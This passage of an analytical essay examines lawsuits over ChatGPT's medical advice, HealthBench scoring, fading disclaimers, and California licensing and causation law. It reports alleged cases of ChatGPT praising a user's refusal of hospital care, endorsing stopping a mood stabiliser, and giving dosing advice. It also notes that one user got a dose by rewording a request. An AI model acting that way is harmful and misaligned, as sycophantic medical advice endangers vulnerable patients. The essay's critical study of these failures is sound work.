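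The question may be irrelevant to Rosenthal's case because the October clause didn't exist for the first ten months of 2025. Even after that, it was a condition on his use of ChatGPT, not an instruction to the model.

### How HealthBench scores an answer

OpenAI released HealthBench, its main public test of health answers, in May 2025. The test has 5,000 simulated conversations between a model and a patient or clinician, and the model has to answer the user's last message (HLTH, 2025). The 262 doctors who worked on it wrote criteria for each conversation, 48,562 in all.

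A criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, according to TechRound. Another model, GPT-4.1, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The score is then

score = points earned / most points available

Take an invented conversation in which a woman writes that lithium makes her hands shake and she plans to stop it.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
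|---|---|---|---|
| Advises contacting the prescriber first | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that stopping suddenly can bring on mania | +8 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks whether she has already stopped | +6 | Yes | No |
| Acknowledges the tremor as a real side effect | +3 | No | Yes |
| Encourages her to stop | −9 | No | Yes |
| Total out of 27 | | 24 | 12 |
| Score | | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Reply B earns nearly half the available points despite encouraging her to stop. A model's average score can't show how often it makes that mistake.

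In OpenAI's results, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored only 0.32, compared with 0.48 for GPT-4.1 and 0.60 for o3. GPT-5's reasoning model reached 0.67 in August 2025. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, GPT-4o scored 0, GPT-5's fast model about 0.26 and its reasoning model 0.46. OpenAI therefore had evidence by May 2025 that o3, which only paying users could choose, gave much better health answers than an earlier version of its default model, GPT-4o, and it kept GPT-4o as the default for three more months.

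GPT-5's score of 0.67 is an average share of points, so it doesn't mean that a third of the answers were failures. Winters' complaint seems to refer to this score when it says that a newer model failed to reach a 70% "success rate" on realistic conversations in August 2025.

GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher than doctors who wrote their own answers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. The comparison needs care because doctors rarely treat patients by typing one long reply, and a thorough reply can earn points on many separate criteria. The grading itself looks reasonable, since GPT-4.1's grades matched a doctor's about as often as two doctors' grades matched. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, a researcher who works on another medical benchmark, praises the use of criteria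 written by physicians.

HealthBench's biggest gap for a case like Rosenthal's is that it can't penalize a model for drifting over several months, because it supplies the earlier messages and grades only the next reply. It also has no real users, who might forget to mention a manic episode. Bean and colleagues' trial showed that such omissions are a serious problem. HealthBench doesn't measure whether anyone follows the advice either.

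Repeated contact also makes rare mistakes likely. If a model gives a dangerous reply to a medication question with probability p, the chance of at least one in n replies is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reply has a 1% chance of being dangerous, a user who asks 200 such questions has about an 87% chance of getting at least one dangerous reply. The 1% and the 200 are invented, and the calculation holds only if the replies are independent. In a real conversation, one bad reply may make another more likely, because it becomes part of the text the model continues.

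### The decline of medical disclaimers

The Model Spec calls for a short disclaimer in medical answers, but models were giving fewer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 common patient questions, three times each. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from 2023 models, 7.5% from 2024 models and 0.97% from 2025 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 gave no disclaimers.

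The decline in disclaimers is less clear than it looks, because the 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and each later average covers a different group of models. Disclaimers hardly declined in answers about medication safety and drug interactions, because they had always been rare there. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its mental health answers but only 0.3% of its medication answers. GPT-4 included one in 43.7% of its mental health answers and in none of its medication answers. The chance of a disclaimer on a question about stopping lithium may have depended on whether the question more closely resembled one about mental health or one about medication.

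Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or couldn't give medical advice, not phrases like "consult your doctor", which the Model Spec accepts as an alternative. A rate near zero therefore doesn't prove that models were breaking OpenAI's rule. The researchers also used the API, so ChatGPT's answers may have differed.

A disclaimer is weak protection because telling users that ChatGPT isn't a doctor doesn't correct a wrong dose. The interface already shows a general reminder to check important information, which regular users probably stop noticing. Sharma and colleagues recommend disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the question. A specific warning, such as one against stopping lithium suddenly, would be even more useful.

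### Long conversations, memory and the Winters lawsuit

A chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far. At the start, that is little more than OpenAI's instructions and one question. After several hundred messages, it is mostly the user's account of his illness and the chatbot's earlier replies, which makes similar replies more likely. If the chatbot has called a plan sensible ten times, a sudden warning would be inconsistent with the preceding text. A model can also process only a limited amount of text at once, so an early mention of bipolar disorder may be left out in a very long conversation.

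OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, published on 26 August 2025, that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly give a suicidal user a helpline number at first, but many messages later give an answer that breaks its safeguards. OpenAI didn't discuss medication, but its explanation doesn't limit the problem to suicide.

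ChatGPT's memory can carry a mistake into a new chat. Suppose a man complains that his psychiatrist got his diagnosis wrong, and memory stores that he "was misdiagnosed with bipolar disorder". A month later, he asks in a new chat whether he still needs his mood stabiliser. ChatGPT now assumes he was misdiagnosed, though no doctor has confirmed it. If it reassures him, that conversation may also shape what it remembers.

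In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a background process that combined information from many conversations, according to a company description quoted in the Winters complaint. This can save a user from repeating his medical history, but it can also increase the risk of confusing what he believes with what a doctor has found.

Winters' lawsuit is the most detailed public account of warnings weakening over time. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he sued on 22 July 2026. According to his complaint, he asked GPT-4o in October 2024 why his thigh went numb, and it advised him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate blood test result in February 2025, it interpreted the result without telling him to see a doctor and offered to help with a treatment plan that included medication.

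In March, ChatGPT allegedly wrote Rosenthal a dosing schedule for two supplements. When he began having dizzy spells in June, it told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and assured him he was right to stay in his recliner. When he said that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, ChatGPT called his choice "incredibly brave". On 13 July, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him, and his doctors thought his immobility was the likely cause.

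The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT recommended Lexapro over other antidepressants and approved taking it with nortriptyline, an older antidepressant, with little warning about side effects. Doctors sometimes combine the two, but Lexapro can raise the level of nortriptyline in the blood, and nortriptyline can lower blood pressure when a person stands up. The combination was therefore questionable for Rosenthal, who was too dizzy to walk to the bathroom.

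The alleged diagnosis of dysautonomia shows how one mistaken premise can support months of advice. If Rosenthal's nervous system was "recalibrating", as ChatGPT put it, rest made sense and each new dizzy spell was an expected part of recovery. Hospital doctors later doubted that he had dysautonomia and thought smaller clots might have caused his symptoms. The stored memories quoted in the complaint are mostly about his character and faith, so the premise may have persisted through the conversations themselves.

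Winters' lawyers claim that disclaimers "disappeared" as he used ChatGPT more, and they include a graph of the decline. By their own account, some advice to see professionals remained. In June, ChatGPT mentioned discussing his symptoms with a neurologist and said certain drugs could help "with a skilled provider". The graph is useful evidence of a decline, but it can't identify the cause. The change from October to February may also have been due to the different questions he asked, or to the updates OpenAI made to GPT-4o in between.

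According to the complaint, OpenAI should have ended such conversations automatically, as it allegedly does with some copyright requests. That would have stopped the bad advice, but it could also leave a frightened person without a reply, and under the Model Spec, ChatGPT must never quit a mental health conversation. A better safeguard might be to track the user's diagnosis and current drugs and check each answer against them, however long the conversation becomes.

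### What OpenAI changed from August to October 2025

OpenAI trained GPT-5, the default model from 7 August, with a method it calls safe completions. Earlier models had mainly learned to either answer a risky request or refuse it, so the exact wording mattered. Sam Nelson, for instance, got a Xanax dose from ChatGPT after changing "high dose" to "moderate amount". GPT-5 instead learned to help as much as it could within safety limits, which may mean giving a partial or general answer. If a user asked for a tapering schedule, it could explain why stopping abruptly is dangerous and what a prescriber would consider, but leave out the doses.

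This should suit medication questions well, but only if the model detects the danger. In its August post, OpenAI described a user who says he can drive around the clock because he went two nights without sleep and realised he is invincible. It admitted that ChatGPT might take this as play and "subtly reinforce it". This is probably the company's most relevant admission, given Rosenthal's reported bipolar symptoms.

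On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models. OpenAI said its tests showed that these models followed safety guidelines more consistently. An updated GPT-5 Instant took over these conversations on 3 October.

OpenAI published its results on 27 October in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Altman had said that month that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

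To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of the warning signs, reviewed them with outside experts and used them to detect matching conversations. It warned that the estimates could change materially, because even a good detector makes many errors when it looks for something rare. For example, if 500 of a million users show signs of mania, a detector that catches 90% of them finds 450. If it also wrongly flags 0.05% of the other users, it adds about 500 false alarms, so more than half the people it flags show no signs of mania.

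The figures describe what users wrote, and they don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms.

OpenAI also reported that the October model behaved as intended 92% of the time in an automated test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, against 27% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI had chosen conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer failures. Even so, 27% is a poor result for the model that was ChatGPT's default in late August and September.

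The clinicians who reviewed replies found a smaller improvement than the automated test showed, with 39% fewer undesired replies from the October model than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. The two results aren't directly comparable because they used different baselines. The automated test may have overstated the improvement, because it scored replies against OpenAI's own descriptions of good behaviour, which the company also used to teach the model. The clinicians didn't always agree on what a good reply was, and their rate of agreement ranged from 71% to 77%.

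OpenAI said it would add mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests evidently did not cover such emergencies when it released GPT-4o or the original GPT-5. None of the published October results covered advice about choosing, dosing or stopping a drug. A calm, well-organised request for help coming off lithium might not have counted as a mental health emergency.

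### ChatGPT Health and the tests of 2026

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI presented as a way to support medical care without replacing it, could identify how urgently a patient needed help. According to Winters' complaint, they used 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine, and varied each one in 16 ways, producing 960 answers. ChatGPT Health failed to recognise the urgency in more than half of the emergencies, and its crisis safeguards activated inconsistently.

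HealthBench could partly hide this serious failure. A reply can earn many HealthBench points for a good explanation and sensible general advice even if it sends someone home who should be in hospital. Ramaswamy and colleagues graded the decision about urgency, but their test doesn't show how well a model handles a request to change psychiatric medication.

In 2026, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT short safety summaries of relevant earlier context to address risks that emerge over time. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, it reported a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases. The summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors that could distort ChatGPT's responses in later conversations. The reported improvements were in cases of suicide, self-harm and harm to others, so it is unclear whether the summaries would help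 a user who had mentioned a bipolar diagnosis months before asking to stop his medication.

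## Whether the advice was medical practice and whether it caused the crisis

OpenAI's rules barred ChatGPT from choosing a drug for a user, but a company doesn't break the law just by breaking its own rules. To win, Rosenthal has to show that OpenAI broke California law or failed to take reasonable care, and that this harmed him.

Press accounts of his suit name only one legal claim, that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. Samanyolu Haber's *ChatGPT'nin tıbbi tavsiyesi hastanelik etti* (2026), a Turkish report, adds to Al Bayan's account that Rosenthal began using ChatGPT in June 2025 to write poetry and came to depend on it. According to the same report, the complaint alleges that ChatGPT gave him wrong information about drug interactions and supported his decision to stop a mood stabiliser his doctor had prescribed. Which mood stabiliser he stopped is still unknown; the class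 includes lithium, valproate and lamotrigine. If the June date is right, he started when GPT-4o was the default model, at least a month after OpenAI withdrew the April update.

His lawyers also argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT more to increase engagement than to keep users safe. This suggests a claim of defective or negligent design, which is standard in the other suits. Tech Justice Law's *Brooks v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman* lists a typical set of claims: strict product liability, negligence and violations of California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Daily Journal, Sam Nelson's parents added a claim of unlicensed practice and also allege misleading suggestions that ChatGPT was a licensed provider. Rosenthal's claims are probably similar, but neither report lists them in full.

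### Section 2052 and software

Section 2052 of California's Business and Professions Code makes it a crime to diagnose, treat or prescribe for a physical or mental condition without a medical licence. Offenders can be fined up to $10,000 and jailed.

The ban is broad enough that the legislature had to exempt family remedies that people give each other at home. Section 2038 defines diagnosis to include any attempt to establish whether a person has a disorder, by any method or device and whether or not anyone pays. It specifically covers using a machine to make a diagnosis and telling the person the result. OpenAI therefore can't defend itself by arguing that ChatGPT is free or automated.

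Software can't commit a crime, so the alleged offender would be OpenAI. In 1938 the California Supreme Court held that a company selling care through its own panel of doctors was practising medicine unlawfully. Human doctors gave the treatment in that case, so it doesn't settle whether a company practises medicine when its software writes the advice. Another statute, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. It took effect on 1 January 2026, before Rosenthal sued but after his hospital stay, so OpenAI could dispute whether it applies.

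Section 2052 also refers to treating people "in this state", and press accounts differ on where Rosenthal lives. Samanyolu Haber places him in San Francisco, while Al Bayan describes him as a man from Washington State. If he was in Washington, OpenAI could argue that nobody treated him in California, and he could reply that the company runs ChatGPT from there. Washington's definition of medical practice might suit him better, because it covers offering to "advise" someone about a disease as well as diagnosing or prescribing.

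Prosecutors enforce section 2052, so Rosenthal needs another law to sue over a violation. He could use the Unfair Competition Law, which allows private suits over unlawful business practices. Zane Shamblin's parents used it to argue that ChatGPT was in effect practising psychotherapy without a licence. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) calls the theories in their suit untested. But a private plaintiff can win only an injunction or the return of money under the Unfair Competition Law, not compensation for an illness.

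The other option is negligence. California courts presume that a defendant was careless if it broke a safety law and the violation caused the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent. New York's highest court rejected a similar inference in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), reasoning that a chiropractor's lack of a licence could not itself have injured his patient, although his lack of skill might have. New York's legislature later changed the rule, but the reasoning is still a problem for Rosenthal. Licensed psychiatrists sometimes give bad advice too, so he will need to show what was wrong with the advice itself.

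### From information to prescription

Section 2052 can't sensibly be read as banning all medical information, because that would make every drug leaflet illegal. Justice Byron White suggested a workable boundary in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), a US Supreme Court case about an investment newsletter. In his view, a person practises a profession when they take a client's affairs "personally in hand" and exercise judgement about that client's circumstances, but not when they publish the same opinion to everyone.

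The invented statements below apply this idea to the three kinds of advice that Rosenthal alleges. They are not medical advice.

| Alleged advice | General information | Personal recommendation | Close to a prescription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a drug | Doctors often use lithium for bipolar disorder | Lithium suits your symptoms better than valproate | Start lithium tonight |
| Giving a dose | The label gives this starting dose | With your history, the lower dose is right for you | Take one tablet now and two from Monday |
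| Endorsing a departure from treatment | Some people stop because of side effects | Given your side effects, you're right to stop | Halve the dose this week, then stop |

ChatGPT can do everything in the table, but it can't order a drug from a pharmacy. If "prescribes" in section 2052 means ordering a drug that way, none of these replies counts as prescribing. If it means telling a sick person what to take, the replies in the right-hand column count and those in the middle column might. The broader reading fits the rest of the law better, since unlicensed healers who give dosing instructions are a typical target of bans on unlicensed practice.

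ChatGPT's alleged advice on which drug to take was a personal recommendation if ChatGPT weighed Rosenthal's own symptoms. If the drug needed a prescription, OpenAI could reasonably reply that a licensed prescriber may have made the final choice. Nobody has reported how he obtained the drugs he allegedly chose with ChatGPT's help.

Dosing advice can fall anywhere on the scale, but fitting a dose to one person's history is much of what a prescriber does. Lawyers in the other suits have focused on this kind of advice. Nelson's parents say that ChatGPT practised medicine by recommending doses, Bloomberg Law reports. Bowen Wan's parents say the same about the tapering schedule it allegedly designed, according to Law360.

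Endorsement is harder to classify as medical practice, because praising a decision looks more like something a friend would do. However, California law restricts a related act, recommending that someone discontinue a prescribed drug. Section 2053.5 lets unlicensed practitioners of alternative medicine work legally if they avoid this and other listed acts. The legislature evidently considered it too dangerous to allow even from people who openly have no licence.

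The word "recommend" is a problem for Rosenthal because both press accounts describe the decision to stop medication as his own, which ChatGPT then supported. His clearest allegation, the one about stopping, may therefore be the weakest under section 2052. The allegations about choosing and dosing drugs fit the law better, but almost no detail about them is public.

### Why AB 489 probably comes too late

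California passed AB 489 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law makes companies that develop or deploy AI subject to the state's rules against falsely claiming a health care licence. It also bars an AI system from using terms that imply a licensed human is providing its advice.

AB 489 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's replies to Rosenthal in 2025, because California courts presume that a new law doesn't apply to earlier conduct unless the legislature clearly intended it to. If the advice he allegedly received after leaving hospital continued into 2026, the law might cover those later replies, but they can't have caused his hospital stay in 2025. Nelson's parents have the same problem with their implied-licensing claim, since their son died seven months before the law took effect.

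AB 489 also targets deception about who is giving the advice. No report says that ChatGPT told Rosenthal it was a doctor, and a chatbot can recommend a dangerous dose while correctly describing itself as software.

### Disclaimers and the user's responsibility

OpenAI can point out that it warned people. In June 2025, the month Rosenthal reportedly began using ChatGPT, Fortune (2025) quoted a spokesperson as saying that, under the terms of service, the product shouldn't substitute for professional advice. An adult who reads such a warning and still follows a chatbot over his doctor bears some responsibility for the result.

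A disclaimer is a poor defence to the licensing claim, though, because someone who prescribes without a licence can break section 2052 even if they're open about not having one. The alternative practitioners mentioned above must tell clients in writing that they aren't licensed physicians and get a signed acknowledgement, but even then they may not recommend stopping a prescribed drug.

Plaintiffs have also used OpenAI's disclaimers as evidence against it. The insurer Nippon Life is suing the company for practising law without a licence in Illinois. According to National Law Review, the insurer argues that OpenAI's policy against relying on ChatGPT for legal advice shows that the company foresaw the risk and added a disclaimer instead of changing the system. The argument is reasonable but could discourage companies from issuing warnings. It is more persuasive when the product's behaviour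 contradicts the warning, as Scott Winters alleges. According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, his claim that disclaimers "faded" with prolonged use has implications for informed consent.

Marketing can also weaken a disclaimer. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits accuse the company of falsely presenting ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". How much Rosenthal saw of the disclaimer and the marketing matters more than what OpenAI published.

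Warnings help OpenAI most when a jury divides the blame. California uses comparative fault, which reduces a plaintiff's damages by his share of responsibility. If a jury put Rosenthal's losses at $1 million and his share at 60%, he would receive $400,000. His lawyers could reply that mania had impaired his judgement and made him less able to act on a warning, but that argument depends on when the mania began.

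### Free speech and the product question

OpenAI has raised a free speech defence, which the plaintiff disputes, in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The defence would have some force in a medication case. People have a right to read about drugs, and if courts punished every wrong answer, chatbots might refuse to discuss side effects. But states can regulate professional conduct even when it consists largely of talking. In 2000 a federal appeals court upheld California's licensing of psychoanalysts on that basis.

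In an earlier case against another chatbot company, Character.AI, the judge rejected the company's First Amendment argument and allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Her refusal to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech applied only to that early stage of the case.

OpenAI's other possible defense is Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Daily Journal reports that Matthew Bergman, the lawyer for Nelson's parents, rejects this defense. He is probably right, because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

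Whether ChatGPT is a product affects what a plaintiff has to prove. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defect even if it was careful. For example, Adam Raine's parents argue that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Focal News reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability.

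Both positions are awkward in a case about medical practice. A company is easier to compare to a doctor if it says it provides a service and that service advises individuals on which drugs to take. If Rosenthal calls ChatGPT a defective product, he has to explain how a product can practise medicine. He can argue both claims in the alternative, but a jury may find one much more natural than the other.

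Federal judges have tried to separate a product's design from the ideas it conveys. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an appeals court refused to apply product liability to the contents of a mushroom encyclopedia after two people relied on it and became severely ill. The judge in the Character.AI case allowed product claims about the app's design but not about the ideas it conveyed. By that reasoning, Rosenthal's claim about praise may fit product law better than his claim about doses, because training that rewarded agreement with users looks like a design choice, while a wrong dose looks like an error in the encyclopedia's contents.

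### The coordinated cases

The California cases could settle some of these questions. On 3 February 2026, the San Francisco court began coordinating suits against OpenAI as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. The proceeding initially covered 12 suits, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* explains that the suits were coordinated because they shared questions of law and fact. The order is meant for efficiency and doesn't decide whether any claim is valid.

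On 1 December, Focal News still described whether ChatGPT is a product as a central issue before Judge Ethan Schulman, which suggests that he had not resolved it. No report found so far describes a ruling by him on section 2052 or disclaimers. Bernard and Hendrix list 13 complaints from 13 and 14 October, and Rosenthal's is not among them. If his suit joins the proceeding later, a ruling that ChatGPT is a service could remove any strict liability claim he has made, but Rosenthal would still have to prove his own illness and its cause.

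California's social media litigation shows that a plaintiff's claim can proceed even if the court doesn't treat the platform as a product. The judge in a separate coordinated proceeding, Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), dismissed the strict product liability claims but let the negligence claim continue. In March 2026, the jury in the first trial found that Meta and Google had negligently designed Instagram and YouTube, and that this had substantially contributed to a plaintiff's mental health problems, as Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown* (2026) reports.

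### The substantial factor test

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The conduct must be more than a remote or trivial factor, but it needn't be the only cause or even the main one. It generally fails the test if the same harm would have happened without it, unless there were two independent causes that would each have been enough alone.

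A defendant can be liable for making an existing illness worse, or for harming someone who was unusually vulnerable, so Rosenthal's earlier symptoms don't defeat his case. But his illness may fully explain the crisis if he would have become just as ill at the same time without ChatGPT.

Rosenthal's main theory has five steps: ChatGPT gave the advice, he believed it, he took or stopped a drug because of it, the change made him ill, and the illness put him in hospital. If each step has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵). In another suit, a woman's ex-boyfriend allegedly stalked her with GPT-4o's help. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in either case, told Daily Journal that causation in her suit was "very attenuated". Rosenthal's chain is shorter because the person who received the advice also became ill.

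### From the advice to the hospital

Complete, dated logs could prove the first step, while selected quotations might leave out a warning.

It is harder to prove that Rosenthal believed the advice. Users in Bean and colleagues' trial often failed to adopt the right suggestion when a model gave it to them, so showing that he received the advice doesn't show that he accepted it. The most useful evidence would be a message in which he expressed doubts about stopping the drug, followed by a reply that removed them. If he had told a friend or his doctor a week earlier that he was finished with the drug, ChatGPT may only have agreed with a decision he had already made. His lawyers could still argue that he would have changed his mind if ChatGPT had warned him. That is plausible, but they would need some evidence that he was open to persuasion.

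Pharmacy records could show whether he stopped collecting the drug. If it was lithium or valproate, a blood test at the hospital could show whether he had been taking it. Neither would show why he stopped. People with mood disorders often stop taking medication without a chatbot's encouragement. In a 2002 review, Lingam and Scott found estimates of non-adherence from 10% to 60%, with a median of 40%. Side effects, cost or an early manic episode could each lead someone to stop.

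The medical step needs expert evidence. Psychiatrists would compare the date he stopped with the first signs of illness and with his earlier episodes, and would also have to consider other drugs. Rosenthal has been diagnosed with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which doctors often treat with stimulants, although he isn't known to have taken one. In a Swedish study by Viktorin and colleagues (2017), people with bipolar disorder who started the stimulant methylphenidate without a mood stabiliser had 6.7 times their previous rate of mania over the next three months. Those who also took a mood stabiliser had no such increase. If Rosenthal was taking a stimulant, stopping the mood stabiliser could have exposed him to the stimulant's effects, and both taking the one and stopping the other would be part of the cause.

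A crisis that follows the decision to stop may still have happened anyway. The share of relapses that stopping explains is roughly

(relapse rate after stopping − relapse rate on the drug)/relapse rate after stopping

In the ANTLER trial of antidepressants, 56% of people who stopped the drug relapsed within a year, compared with 39% of those who kept taking it. Stopping therefore accounts for about 30% of the relapses among those who stopped (17/56), and most of the people who relapsed would probably have done so within the year anyway. For antipsychotics, Leucht and colleagues found rates of 64% and 27%, so stopping accounts for about 58% (37/64). A relapse after stopping is therefore weak evidence that stopping caused it when the drug is an antidepressant, and fairly good evidence when it is an antipsychotic.

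That difference can decide a case, because in 1995 a federal appeals court applying California law held that plaintiffs who relied on statistics had to show that a drug more than doubled the risk, which corresponds to a share above 50%. Neither figure applies directly to mood stabilisers, and the formula can leave out relapses that stopping merely brought forward. Rosenthal's timeline could be stronger evidence, especially if he became manic within a few weeks of stopping lithium, when relapses are most common.

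Hospital notes should show why doctors admitted Rosenthal and why his stay became compulsory. If they describe mania after he stopped a mood stabiliser, they would support his account. A reaction to a different drug would help his case only if ChatGPT had recommended that drug. Advice he received after an admission can't have caused it, though the advice might have prolonged his illness or led to a later admission.

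Rosenthal also alleges a cause of the crisis that doesn't depend on medication. According to Al Bayan, he claims that constant encouragement and praise made his mental state worse. Pharmacy records and blood tests can't establish whether that is true, so experts would need to check whether his messages became more disordered after ChatGPT praised him or were already disordered before it did.
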